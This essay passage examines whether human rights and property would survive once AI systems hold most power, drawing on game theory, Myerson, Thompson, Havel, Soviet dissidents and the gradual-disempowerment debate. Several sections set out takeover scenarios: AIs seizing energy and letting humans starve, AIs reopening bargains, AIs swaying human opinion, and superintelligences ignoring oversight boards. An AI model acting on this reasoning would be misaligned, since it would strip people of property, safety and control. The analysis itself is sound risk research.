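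This total leaves out the players' impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades, but that is true only if the players are very patient. With a discount factor of δ, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. If they trade every day, they must value next year's income at more than about 80 per cent of this year's. If they trade once a year, hardly anyone would be patient enough. Small trades therefore prevent an attack only if they are frequent, or if the gains are large compared with what an attacker could seize.

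Even when trade is worth more than conflict, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

Humans must also have something to sell. Trade in resources ends once they reach whoever values them most, so in the long run the argument depends on human labour. Salib and Goldstein use the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, to explain how labour could stay valuable. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty would take a full hour but charge only $300, so Alice hires her.

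An AI might hire humans to look after its computers for the same reason, even if it could do the work better itself. If it is short of computer chips, paying humans to do the work frees chips for more valuable tasks. If it is short of energy, hiring humans is a poor choice because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that in that case the AI would do better to seize the world's power production and let humans starve.

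An AI that had no use for human labour might still prefer a settlement to a fight. If war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, which leaves 20 per cent to bargain over. Humans could expect less from a settlement if the AI were stronger and war less destructive. If the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent, it could expect about 98 per cent from fighting, so it would have no reason to leave humans more than about 2 per cent.

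Speaking to Filan in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib agreed that the argument does not apply to AIs too weak to threaten anyone or so strong that they have nothing to fear, though it covers a wide range in between. Because the argument treats all AIs as one player, it could work with a single AI, if that AI still wanted what humans supply. Assadi's version needs many AIs but would work even if humans supplied nothing.

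### Pensioners and small shareholders

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares humans in an AI economy to pensioners. By his estimate, roughly a fifth of a six-figure American income goes to old people. Hardly anyone would choose to give that much to a retired stranger, but people pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. They might leave if the tax were 99 per cent or if the law stopped them working. Patel thinks AIs would accept human laws on similar terms, because an AI that left to build its own economy in the desert would grow more slowly than rivals that leased car factories and bought electricity from humans.

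The comparison with American pensioners makes it easier to see how people can support a group they feel no special loyalty to. But pensioners also vote, and their votes count. Most workers expect to grow old themselves, while an AI may not. Assadi was wary of relying on the same analogy because people have particular norms about the old. Patel's point about leased factories holds only while humans own things that AIs cannot quickly build.

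Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, where Assadi works, argues that people who can no longer sell their labour could still legally own land, businesses and investments, and trade these with AIs. He considers the objection that much stronger AIs could simply take these assets, and replies that the rest of humanity could already easily overpower any one of us. Most of us do not live in fear of this, he says, because society as a whole maintains laws against murder and theft.

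That describes the law-keeping majority well, but it doesn't show that a majority of AIs would include humans in the arrangement. People maintain laws against murder partly because each of them could be murdered.

Humans' share of wealth could also shrink without any theft. Suppose humans start with 99 per cent of all wealth and earn 5 per cent a year on it, while AIs earn 10 per cent, and both reinvest all their earnings. The AIs own half of all wealth after about 99 years and 99 per cent of it after 200. Humans would still be much richer than when they started, as in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Assadi also expects AIs to control most property eventually, because they will earn more than people and invest it. The protection he has in mind would cover whatever humans still own by then.

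### When the argument applies

This view holds only if there are many AIs, with power spread among them. If one AI had more power than all the others together, it would not need to recruit allies and would have little reason to fear that violating human rights would set a precedent for violating its own. The AIs must also be bad enough at acting together that they still need property rights to settle who owns what.

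Assadi expects that AIs will probably arrive gradually and build up savings and contracts under human law before they could do without it. Their skills are uneven, so for a time they will need to work alongside people. This reason weakens as the remaining gaps in their skills close. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster, at 5 to 10 per cent, because he thinks the supply of chips and of new data from the outside world could not grow quickly enough to support it.

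The argument holds only if AI progress continues after humans are obsolete, or weaker AIs remain necessary for some other reason. AIs also need enforceable rights of their own, and must not be hostile to humans as such. Assadi's personal guess is that the risk of human extinction or enslavement is 5 to 10 per cent if people give AIs property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk is that one AI or a well-coordinated group quickly outgrows the rest of the world economy, so that these conditions fail. He still expects wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property.

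Filan raised the possibility of a chain reaction, in which each AI has perhaps only a 0.5 per cent chance of robbing humans, but a single robbery makes the next more likely. With a hundred AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one robbery is 39 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system. That would require them to treat the robbery of a human as a threat to themselves.

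The argument from trade applies mainly to case 1, where humans can still harm the stronger party, if only by refusing to trade. Grace's and Assadi's arguments matter most in case 2. With the figures used earlier, the stronger party in case 2 would gain 10 from breaking a human right and lose 6, of which 3 comes from the reaction of other powerful parties. For the right to hold, the loss from that reaction would have to be more than 7.

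In case 3 there are no such parties. Assadi says that if one AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, could do everything it needed by itself, property rights would not stop it from taking everyone else's property.

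## The view that rulers need the forms they inherit

In Shakespeare's *Richard II*, the king plans to seize the inheritance of his exiled cousin, the Duke of Hereford. His uncle York asks him, "How art thou a king but by fair sequence and succession?" Richard owes his crown to the same rule of inheritance that entitles Hereford to his father's lands, so breaking the rule would weaken his own claim to be king. The economist Roger Myerson opened *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), a study of why rulers accept limits, with York's warning.

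Weingast and Assadi expect restraint to come from others, who would resist a breach or fear being next. York argues that a ruler who breaks the form that gave him authority puts his own position at risk, because people may stop obeying him even if nobody feels threatened. Of the four costs, this is mainly L, loss of legitimacy, though some rulers also believe in the rules they rule by, which adds to U.

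### Thompson on the Black Act

The historian E. P. Thompson reached this view by studying a law that seems unlikely to support it. His book *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) is about the Black Act of 1723, which made about fifty offences punishable by death, including stealing deer and cutting down trees. *An Unqualified Human Good* (Cole, 2001) describes the conflict behind the Act, in which Parliament was turning common land into private property, often without compensating the villagers who had long grazed animals and foraged there. The law treated villagers who kept doing so as criminals.

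After 258 pages on this injustice, Thompson ended by calling the rule of law "an unqualified human good", which dismayed many of his fellow Marxists. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The rhetoric and the rules of a society* reprints much of his reasoning. The landed class ruled eighteenth-century England less by military force than through the courts, with their ceremonies and public hangings. This worked only while people thought the courts were fair. People would not be fooled, Thompson wrote, "by the first man who puts on a wig", and a plainly unjust law would "mask nothing, legitimize nothing". The courts therefore had to follow their own rules and sometimes be just. Small tenants who could afford a lawyer occasionally won.

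The landowners also needed the law for themselves. It protected their estates from the king and upheld their inheritances and marriage settlements. But its rules were general, so they could not reserve it for their own class. Around 1800, when the government was struggling against radicals such as Thomas Paine, it could have abandoned the rule of law and governed by force. Thompson says the rulers "surrendered to the law" instead, because the alternative was to repudiate 150 years of constitutional legality.

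A legal system may need little fairness to stay respectable. A review in The New York Review of Books of Thompson's book and a companion volume attributed the law's standing to "shrewd tokenism", such as occasionally hanging a member of the ruling class. Rulers can also take a great deal while keeping to legal forms, as when Parliament abolished villagers' rights to the common land by statute and the landowners kept their own titles.

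In the example society, an AI system that wanted the retired teacher's dividend would therefore do better to draft a bill to take it than to stop the payment. On Thompson's argument, the system has a reason to avoid open theft, but much less reason to avoid changing the law slowly through bills that parliament passes without understanding them.

### Why a leader might accept a court

Thompson's rulers needed their subjects to believe in the law, while Myerson's model is about what a ruler's own supporters must believe. A leader fighting for power promises to reward the captains who fight for him, but once he has won, he can save money by breaking his promise. The captains can foresee this, so they may refuse to fight for him.

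Myerson imagines an island that pays its ruler an income of 90. Suppose this income is yearly, a new challenger arrives every five years on average, and everyone discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. Each battle costs a captain 5, and a leader with 30 captains has an even chance against a rival with 30. Then a captain will fight only if he expects at least 2.5 a year after victory. Paying 30 captains this much costs 75 a year, so the leader keeps 15.

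Once he has won, he could keep all 90. What happens next depends on his court, where his captains meet and learn how he has treated each of them. The table shows what all his future income is worth to him after a victory.

| | Captains can only refuse to fight next time | Captains can depose him at once |
|---|---|---|
| **He pays them** | 100 | 100 |
| **He cheats them** | 360 | 0 |

If the captains can punish him only by refusing to fight next time, he does better by breaking his promise to pay them, because he has 90 a year until the next challenger defeats him. The captains therefore don't believe the promise, and he can't raise an army or win power. If they can depose him, he does better by paying, and because they know this, they will fight for him. Before the battle he then has an even chance of winning something worth 100, so accepting a court that could depose him is worth 50 to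 him.

Myerson calls the standards that the captains enforce a leader's "personal constitution". These standards need not protect anyone else. If the captains regard some people as alien, the leader can cheat those people without losing the captains' trust. But the captains can also enforce a written constitution if breaking it would seem to them like cheating one of them. Myerson thinks this is most likely when the leader regularly promised to obey the constitution while building his following.

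Stalin abused his own courtiers and kept power. Myerson's explanation is that Stalin spread so much suspicion that his supporters could not act together. Myerson considers such tyrannies exceptional, because early supporters would not have helped a leader they expected to turn on them. The secure privileges that the Soviet party elite gained after Stalin's death fit Myerson's model better.

### AI titles that come from human ones

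In the example society, AI systems hold their positions through grants from humans. A board elected by shareholders appointed the system that manages the electricity company. An act of parliament gives the police system its powers. An AI that bought a wind farm from a human owns it only if the seller owned it.

Suppose a rival AI wants the wind farm. If AIs have declared human titles void, the rival can argue that the seller had nothing to sell. Lawyers call this doubt a cloud on title. It gives the AI that owns the wind farm a reason to defend human property, including the teacher's shares, even if that AI will never become obsolete and doesn't care about her. Unlike Assadi's AIs, which worry about the precedent that a robbery would set, this AI is protecting its claim to property it already has.

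The argument seems strongest for offices. An AI that governs in parliament's name relies on parliament having had the authority to appoint it, and if parliament were abolished, it would be awkward to explain why the appointment still stood. The argument is weaker for things that AIs make themselves. If AIs build most of the economy's factories and computers, a growing share of their wealth will never have been bought from a human, although the land underneath might have been.

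AIs could also avoid the problem by declaring human titles void from a chosen date and confirming everything they had acquired before it. This would be inconsistent, but so was Parliament's treatment of common land. Richard's fate is an ambiguous precedent too. He lost his crown to Hereford, as York had feared, but Hereford was then able to rule as Henry IV, although he was not next in line, because enough powerful people recognised him as king.

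Myerson explains why recognition can be enough. If two peasants both claim the same ripe field, they fight and both lose. A ruler whom both recognise can award the field to one of them without sending soldiers, because his decision is a focal point.

An old land register could settle claims among AIs in the same way. This would give human titles some protection during a transition, particularly if AIs disagree about what should replace those titles. But the AIs could still agree to copy the register and leave out the humans.

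### Why dissidents appealed to laws they did not trust

In his 1978 essay *The Power of the Powerless*, the playwright Václav Havel asked why dissidents in communist Czechoslovakia kept citing rights that everyone knew were binding only when the government wished. He accepted that the legal code was largely a facade. The police could falsify evidence against a young man who had copied a banned novel, and he would go to prison even if the court followed every deadline and procedure.

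Havel thought officials needed the facade of legality. It let judges and prosecutors believe they were upholding the law, and without this excuse the state would have found it harder to recruit them. The legal code also gave the parts of the state a common language, and its sections on citizens' rights supported the government's claim to legitimacy at home and abroad. Officials therefore had to respond when someone asked them to follow the law, because ignoring the request would weaken their excuse.

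Havel had often seen police officers or judges suddenly become anxious to do everything correctly when they faced an experienced dissident or a brave lawyer and the public knew the officials' names. He thought this anxiety limited and slowed the despotism behind the procedure but did not remove it. He also wrote that a classical dictatorship, in which a ruler simply imposes his will, has much less need of a legal code.

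### The Soviet rights movement

Dissidents in Moscow had used this approach since the 1960s. Nathans (2017), in *The Dictatorship of Reason*, notes that historians often credit it to the mathematical logician Aleksandr Esenin-Volpin. On 5 December 1965, the anniversary of Stalin's constitution, he helped organise a demonstration in Pushkin Square to demand a public trial for Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel, two writers arrested for publishing their work abroad.

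According to participants cited by Voci libere in URSS, a project on uncensored Soviet writing, between 80 and 200 people came. The police arrested 22 of them and soon released them, but their institutes expelled them. Time reported that two officers questioned Esenin-Volpin for two and a half hours about his poster, which read "Respect the Soviet Constitution". When they asked whether he was addressing the country's rulers, he replied that this was the officers' suggestion, and that the rulers could have the advice if the officers thought they needed it.

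The officers could hardly call the slogan anti-Soviet. In *Chain Reactions*, a review of Nathans's history of the movement, David-Fox (2025) explains that the authorities felt bound by laws Stalin's police had ignored, because they had given up mass terror and widespread torture and worried about foreign opinion. An essay in The New York Review of Books argued that Soviet officials also wanted enough law to protect themselves from another Stalin, but not enough to threaten their own power. In Myerson's terms, the elite was protecting its own court, and dissidents could sometimes use the same rules.

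Dissidents wrote manuals on how to do this. One by Vladimir Albrekht advised witnesses to ask the interrogator to write each question into the official record before they answered it, which discouraged improper questions. Nathans told The Moscow Times that the movement aimed to make the system "live up to its own laws" (*Benjamin Nathans' 'To the Success of Our Hopeless Cause' Shortlisted*, 2025). He estimated that the movement never had more than one or two thousand core activists in a country of 250 million.

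The state found ways around its own courts. Edele (2025), in *Moscow's rights-defenders*, recounts that dissidents embarrassed the government by using trials to display its hypocrisy, so the KGB, the Soviet security service, relied more on methods that needed no trial. These included threats, forced emigration and confinement in psychiatric hospitals. The KGB also ruined the careers of dissidents and their relatives. Still, Nathans thinks the number of dissidents killed in the 1960s and 1970s was very small, perhaps fewer than five, and a movement of this kind could not have existed under Stalin.

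### Helsinki and Charter 77

In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords with the United States, Canada and most of Europe. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted Western governments to accept eastern Europe's postwar borders. In return he accepted human rights commitments that he thought nobody could enforce. Dissidents soon set up groups in Moscow, Kyiv, Tbilisi, Vilnius and Yerevan to report violations. On 5 December 1976 people again stood in silent protest in Pushkin Square. A KGB report to the Central Committee, *On the provocative demonstration by antisocial elements on Pushkin Square in Moscow* (1976), put the word "violations" in quotation marks.

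Charter 77 (1977), a declaration by Havel and others in Czechoslovakia, compared the rights in the international covenants with what the government did. The covenants guaranteed religious freedom, for example, while officials withdrew clergymen's permission to work. The declaration also explained that rights on paper failed because Party leaders could give political orders to every institution in the country, and the constitution did not regulate those orders.

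The accords did not protect the people who relied on them most. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, ordered a crackdown on the Helsinki groups, and by the early 1980s his officers had almost destroyed the human rights movement. According to The Pulitzer Prizes (2025), which honoured Nathans's book, punishments over the life of the movement included labour camps, psychiatric confinement and exile.

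Historians give the dissidents some credit for later changes, but few treat the accords as decisive. Nathans argues that dissidents had never before had such a tangible effect on Soviet relations with the West, though part of that effect came from the crackdown, which helped end a period of reduced tension between the superpowers. He calls the dissidents one factor among many. David-Fox sees a strong case that the movement weakened the state's legitimacy by exposing its contempt for its own laws, and notes that Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the late 1980s seemed to borrow the dissidents' ideas of openness and the rule of law. Edele is more cautious and thinks banned literature had a wider effect than the legal campaign. None of them can separate the effects of the accords from those of everything else happening to the Soviet Union, including Gorbachev's choices.

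The Crimean Tatars' experience suggests that the audience for these appeals mattered more than the number of people making them. Stalin had deported the Tatars from their homeland, and in 1966 they gathered 120,000 signatures on a single petition. They did not win the right to return until 1989. The Moscow dissidents seldom gathered more than four hundred signatures, but they knew foreign journalists, whose reports came back into the country by shortwave radio. Some of what looks like a ruler's need for legitimacy may therefore be P, pressure from other powerful parties, in this case Western governments.

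A government can also remove the conflict between its laws and its conduct by changing the laws. Edele argues that Vladimir Putin did this in Russia, where an elected parliament passes repressive laws and referendums approve changes to the constitution. One monitoring group counted 1,656 political prisoners in October 2025. Dissidents who ask the Russian state to obey its own laws now gain less, because the laws allow much of what it does to them.

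### Villagers with allies higher up

The political scientists Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li studied a milder version of the same tactic in *Rightful Resistance in Rural China* (2006). Villagers used central government laws and policies against local officials who broke them. They cited the official limits on rural fees when local officials overcharged them, and the law on village committees when officials rigged elections. They presented themselves as loyal citizens asking the state to keep its promises.

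O'Brien and Li found that success depended on divisions within the state. Villagers did best when they could find higher-level officials who agreed with them or had their own reasons to discipline subordinates. Local officials could ignore villagers who had no such allies, or punish them for complaining. Central leaders had reason to listen because they could not watch every village themselves and overcharging made the government unpopular.

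If a regulator ignored the teacher's complaint, she could likewise take it to the AI system that supervised the regulator. That system might help her if it was separate from the regulator and needed evidence of whether its subordinates were following instructions. If one system ran every level, she would have no higher official to appeal to.

### Rulers who no longer need willing humans

Each of these restraints depends on the ruler needing someone's cooperation. The English landowners needed villagers to accept the courts, Myerson's leader needs captains to fight, and the Czechoslovak state needed people to work as judges and prosecutors. An AI system that decides benefit claims does not need an excuse for the work it does, and it has no neighbours who will hear that it broke the rules.

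Losing this restraint could matter even while humans can still do serious harm. With the earlier figures, the four costs total 12 against a gain of 10. If the ruler replaced its human staff with AIs that did not care about its legitimacy, and no longer needed its subjects' consent, L would fall from 2 to zero and the total would be 10, which no longer exceeds the gain.

Myerson also notes that, from ancient Greece to modern Europe, military competition often drove states to extend political rights, because they needed the loyalty of larger armies. People have little reason to make sacrifices now if they will have no power to claim their reward later. A state whose soldiers are machines would not have to give its human population rights in return for their loyalty as soldiers.

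If many AIs with different goals share power, one that wants to lead the others might still have to persuade them. Like Myerson's leader, it may need a court of other AIs to make its promises believable. Human rights would then survive if those AIs saw a breach of the constitution as a sign that the leader might cheat them too. In Myerson's account of democracies, politicians who built their support while obeying the constitution would shock their followers by breaking it, but those who rose through violence or corruption would not. By the same reasoning, AIs that gained office through years of lawful service would have more to lose from a breach than AIs that had seized office. This protection would disappear if the ruler governed through copies of itself that shared its goals, since it would not have to promise them anything.

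People could also train AI staff to refuse unlawful orders, the way some human officials have refused them. Such staff might uphold the law more reliably than the prosecutors Havel described. But whoever controls their training could instead train them to obey, while a government could not easily remove a prosecutor's conscience.

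## The view that empty forms are discarded

In early 1788, while New Yorkers were debating whether to ratify the proposed Constitution of the United States, James Madison warned them in *The Federalist 48* that written limits on power do little by themselves. Most of the American states had written down the limits of each branch's powers and trusted these "parchment barriers" to hold. Madison thought the states had greatly overrated such barriers, and that the weaker branches needed a better defence against the stronger.

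Madison's first example was Virginia, whose constitution required the branches to be separate. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, had written that the legislature controlled the pay of judges and executive officers and could end some of their appointments, so they were unlikely to resist it. If they did, legislators could pass their decision as a statute, which the other branches had to obey. In Pennsylvania, an official council found that legislators had failed to print bills for the public, violated the right to a jury trial and altered judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed. Madison acknowledged that the war with Britain explained some of these breaches.

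Madison still wanted a written constitution, but one that gave each branch some control over the others. Weingast could accept that, since in his model a constitution works because citizens who can hurt the ruler defend it. The fourth view of ceremonial rights extends Madison's warning to rights that nobody powerful defends, and predicts that whoever holds effective power will sooner or later ignore or abolish them.

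### What a focal point cannot do

Someone who holds this view can accept every step of Weingast's model and still expect written rights to fail. A game in Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* helps explain why. Two sides at war each choose whether to fight with limits. Each gets 0.4 if both do and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3.

In this game, each side does best by matching what it expects from the other, so mutual restraint and total war are both equilibria. Focal points, such as a coastline or the custom of not using nuclear weapons, can help both sides settle on restraint, the better outcome, but only because it is already an equilibrium. If fighting without limits against a restrained enemy had a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.3, each side would do better by dropping its restraint, whatever it expected of the other, and no focal point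 would help.

The same thing can happen to Anna and Beth. In their game the ruler gets 6 if he leaves both alone, and nothing if he robs either of them and both resist. Suppose he acquires a police force of machines and gets 7 even when both resist. Then he does better by robbing them in every round, whatever they do. A focal point can influence which self-enforcing arrangement people settle on, but it cannot make an arrangement self-enforcing.

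Goldstein adds that a limit holds more easily when both sides have something similar to protect. An army may spare the enemy's civilians so that the enemy will spare its own. AIs may have no civilians or cities, so people might have nothing equivalent to spare in return.

### Bargains that the stronger side can reopen

People often win rights when they are strong enough to demand them. If their strength later fades, the other side may want to reopen the bargain. Political scientists who study war call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some deal to a fight, but they can't reach it because one side couldn't be trusted to keep it. Goldstein thinks the problem will be severe between humans and AIs because AIs are likely to keep getting stronger, perhaps in sudden jumps.

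Suppose humans and AIs have 100 units of income to divide in each of two periods. A war would destroy a fifth of the remaining income, and the winner would take the rest. Humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 10 per cent chance in the second. The table shows each side's expected total income.

| | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 144 | 16 |
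| Humans take everything first, then both keep a promise to split equally | 150 | 50 |
| Humans take everything first, then the AIs reopen the deal | at most 128 | at least 72 |

Both sides prefer the second row to the first. But once the second period comes, the AIs can expect 72 from a war, so they will not settle for the 50 they were promised. If humans foresee this, they do better by attacking at once, and AIs who foresee the attack have a reason to strike first. Otherwise, humans will accept the deal and then lose much of what they were promised.

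The people of the example society are in that last position. They got their shares and vetoes when AI systems still needed people. A new constitution would have the same weakness, because the AIs could reopen it too.

Goldstein cites work by Fearon suggesting that when power shifts smoothly, rational parties may be able to avoid war by continuing to bargain. But the weaker side would have to keep making concessions, so bargaining might save lives but leave people with few of the rights they began with.

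Bargains over power itself are especially unstable, because any concession changes what each side can demand next. Goldstein's examples are an off-switch for AIs and a right for AIs to improve themselves. In the example society, parliament's veto over armed force is a right of this kind. An AI that is gaining power would have more reason to remove that veto than to stop the retired teacher's dividend, although her dividend may depend on the veto.

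### Why states and markets served people

The version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, does not depend on a war or a plot. The paper distinguishes explicit control over institutions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the influence people have because institutions cannot run without them. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to educate its workers and keep them healthy. It also needs soldiers and police officers who will follow orders, and companies need staff and customers. On this account, votes and civil liberties have lasted partly because rulers would have seriously harmed themselves by removing them.

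AI could remove this need one decision at a time. A company might replace its staff to cut costs, and a finance ministry might come to rely on taxes from AI companies. Once machines can do the work of the police and the army, a revolt is no longer much of a threat, so a government risks less by rolling back liberties. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people might formally keep the vote while their votes mattered less. Losses in one area could also speed up losses in another, since economic power affects culture and politics.

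They compare this future to rentier states, whose governments live on income from resources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to help people. It also claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both spend much of their oil income on their citizens while giving them little say in government. They are closer to relative disempowerment, and suggest that a state can support people it does not need to tax. But they still rely on human officials and soldiers, and their rulers have reason to fear a revolt. A government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal the proposed tax.

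One reply is that people could use their political power to make up for their lost economic power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, makes this argument and expects humans to still be able to vote and regulate AI. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that defences of human influence often shift the burden from one social system to another, as happens in the example society. If the electricity company withholds the teacher's dividend, she relies on the courts. The courts rely on parliament, which relies on AI systems to carry out its laws. Their owners could try to change how the systems behave, but ownership is the right that the teacher was trying to enforce.

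If political rights can stand on their own, history should include groups that lost all their economic power and kept their political power. Retired people are a poor example, because many own homes and savings and most have relatives who work. Europe's landed aristocracy lost political influence as its share of the economy shrank. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, uses the aristocracy's decline during the Industrial Revolution to argue that humans could lose control even if they began by owning all the capital and nobody took it by force.

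Barnett, replying to Kulveit and colleagues, pointed to the same decline in the aristocrats' influence but noted that people generally don't regard it as bad. However, the aristocrats lost their influence to other people in their own country, and the same law protected both their property and the new industrialists'. The decline is good evidence that political influence tends to follow economic power, but it doesn't show that people who lose influence also lose their property or safety.

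### A city owned by mice

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have a thought experiment about how long ownership without power could last. It appears in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a city whose founders give most of the property and all the big decisions to ordinary mice, which vote by running over a board with options written on it. By law, the human residents must obey the mice and use the mice's property for the mice's benefit.

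Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power and that later laws would no longer give the mice most of the property. They don't claim to know when this would happen or what government would follow. They argue that one can see the arrangement is out of equilibrium without knowing either, though they accept that the prediction is not certain.

The comparison understates the abilities of humans, who can read contracts, sue, complain and explain what they want. The residents have also never lived under mouse law, whereas AIs would have started work under human law and might hold their own property through it. But these differences matter only if they give AIs a reason to obey human law. A mouse that could speak and hire a lawyer would still have trouble keeping the city hall if no resident had a reason to side with it.

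Some limited laws protect pets and ecosystems, which cannot enforce anything themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute these laws to human values and taste. Of the four costs, the laws rest on unwillingness (U), so an AI would need similar feelings about humans to protect them in the same way.

The AI researcher Simon Lermen makes a broader case in *On owning galaxies* (2026). He is responding to writers, including Patel, who expect property rights to survive superintelligence, so that shares in AI companies might one day buy whole galaxies. Lermen thinks property has always depended on force, whether the owner's, a state's or some other organisation's. He thinks a chief executive who had an AI loyal only to him would not step down because the board had a legal right to dismiss him, and that a superintelligence with its own goals would care no more about a document putting the board in charge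 of it.

Kulveit reaches a similar conclusion about ownership in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026). A property right is often a row in a database that a state or company runs. Enforcing it requires force, the ability to monitor people, and the will to act as an independent enforcer. In the example society, AI systems have the first two, and the teacher has to hope they have the third.

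Lermen's historical example is the Aztec empire, which was rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took its gold. By contrast, when Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out the next year. Kuwait could not have recovered its oil alone, but other powerful countries did not want Iraq to have it. Lermen's examples are therefore stronger evidence against rights that depend on the owner's strength than against rights that a third party has reason to defend.

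### Why each cost might fall towards zero

Supporters of this view expect each of the four costs of breach to shrink as AI systems take over. The first is R, retaliation by the holders of the right. People could not strike effectively if machines did their work, or revolt if machines guarded the streets. Goldstein limits his analysis of war to AIs with roughly human-level power because he thinks conflict does less damage as one side pulls ahead. On this view, a far stronger AI would not need to plan for human retaliation.

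People might also retaliate by refusing to trade. To explain why AIs might still want human labour, Salib and Goldstein used the example of a lawyer, Alice, who pays Betty to do her tax return. Kulveit objects that an AI, unlike Alice, can start a copy of itself to do the tax return, so it would pay Betty no more than the cost of running the copy. Human wages could fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, or a tenth of a cent an hour where the minimum is ten dollars. He adds that the cost of dealing with slow human workers could push the wage to zero, much as employers today have no use for five-year-olds. Salib and Goldstein's case of scarce chips still applies, but only while the shortage lasts.

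Assadi relies on the second cost, P, which is the reaction of other powerful parties. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that there will be several competing AIs. One AI might get so far ahead that it had no rivals, or several might build a single successor to pursue their combined goals. On this view, if many AIs did survive, they would recognise one another's property but not that of humans.

Loss of legitimacy, L, harms a ruler less once machines have replaced the ruler's staff. An AI government might also be able to win approval without respecting anyone's rights. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AIs to small children, whose parents can often change what they want by explaining things or showing them something new. If AIs could change human opinions that easily, people might come to think that a government that had cancelled their votes was entitled to rule.

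That leaves U, the stronger party's own unwillingness. Lermen asks readers to imagine being a superintelligence that could either keep the universe or hand it to humans, obey them and perhaps one day be replaced. He finds it hard to imagine many goals that would favour the second choice. He argues that even a benevolent AI might not respect existing property, because it would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. People might live well under such an AI, but because of its goodwill rather than their old property titles.

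Competition might also make an AI less scrupulous. At a 2025 workshop on life after artificial general intelligence, Morgan MacInnes presented joint work with Allan Dafoe arguing that rivalry sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied with a model in which two competing states can both maintain their citizens' welfare. David Duvenaud, the workshop's organiser and one of Kulveit's co-authors, wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that he had still heard no especially plausible account of how human interests would be respected. He thought the best plan was still basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

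### What the view still has to explain

Some rights have outlasted their holders' power, so the strong do not discard every empty form. Queen Victoria, in Bagehot's account, kept her palaces, income and title even though the Crown had lost any usable veto. Courts carry out the wills of dead people, who can neither retaliate nor vote.

A supporter of the view can answer that these rights were easy to honour, or that somebody else wanted to keep them. The Queen's ministers would have gained little by removing her, and on Bagehot's account they gained something from the loyalty she attracted. The living uphold wills partly because they want their own upheld. This answer is reasonable, but it narrows the view. The view now predicts that the strong will discard rights that get in their way and may tolerate those that are easy to honour for a long time, so the teacher's dividend might outlast parliament's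 veto over the army.

How much humans own also matters. The mice own most of their city, so the residents would gain a great deal by taking it. Humans who owned only a small part of a much larger economy would be a less tempting target, but only if some of the four costs of a breach remained. Without those costs, even a small gain would be worth taking.

Another weakness is that Yudkowsky and Soares predict a later city with different laws but give no date, so the mice could rule for three centuries without proving them wrong. For the teacher, a right that lasted another thirty years would be about as good as a permanent one, though it might not be for her grandchildren.

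Writers who hold this view also disagree about what it means for rights to be discarded. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the laws themselves to change. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue while meaning less, in which case the laws would look much the same. A historical test of the view would therefore have to examine what rights did for people as well as whether they remained in law.

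*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption while humans gradually lose power. If progress stalled while power stations still needed human engineers, for example, those engineers would keep their leverage, and the retaliation cost would never reach zero.

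The blogger Scott Alexander, replying to Lermen, agreed that property rights might not survive, but he thought a superintelligence might be aligned in roughly the way companies are trying to align AI now. It would follow published rules requiring it to obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board. People with money and influence would want to keep the existing order, and others would have little time to organise a revolution.

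Alexander also thought a chief executive would find it hard to redirect an AI in secret. The executive would have to replace the researchers who train it with loyal and highly competent people, keep everyone else quiet for months, and stay far enough ahead of other companies and governments that they could not intervene. Another commenter replied that a whole company might still take control of the rest of the world, even if one executive could not take control of the company.

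Lermen replied that companies had written the current rules for chatbots and that most of those rules would be irrelevant to a superintelligence. He also doubted that training an AI to follow a document would make it want to follow the document once it had a real chance to take over.

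## Whether anyone able to punish a breach remains

Weingast and the writers who expect empty forms to be discarded agree that a written right is weak if nobody can make a breach costly. They disagree about whether people could still do so once AI systems held most of the power. How well people use their ability to punish breaches also matters, and economists have studied this in the laboratory.

### Dividing and conquering in the laboratory

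Cason and Mui paid 378 students at two universities to play the game of the ruler, Anna and Beth for about 50 rounds. Each student kept the role of ruler or citizen throughout. The instructions never mentioned robbery or resistance. The ruler chose an "earnings square", and each citizen chose X or Y.

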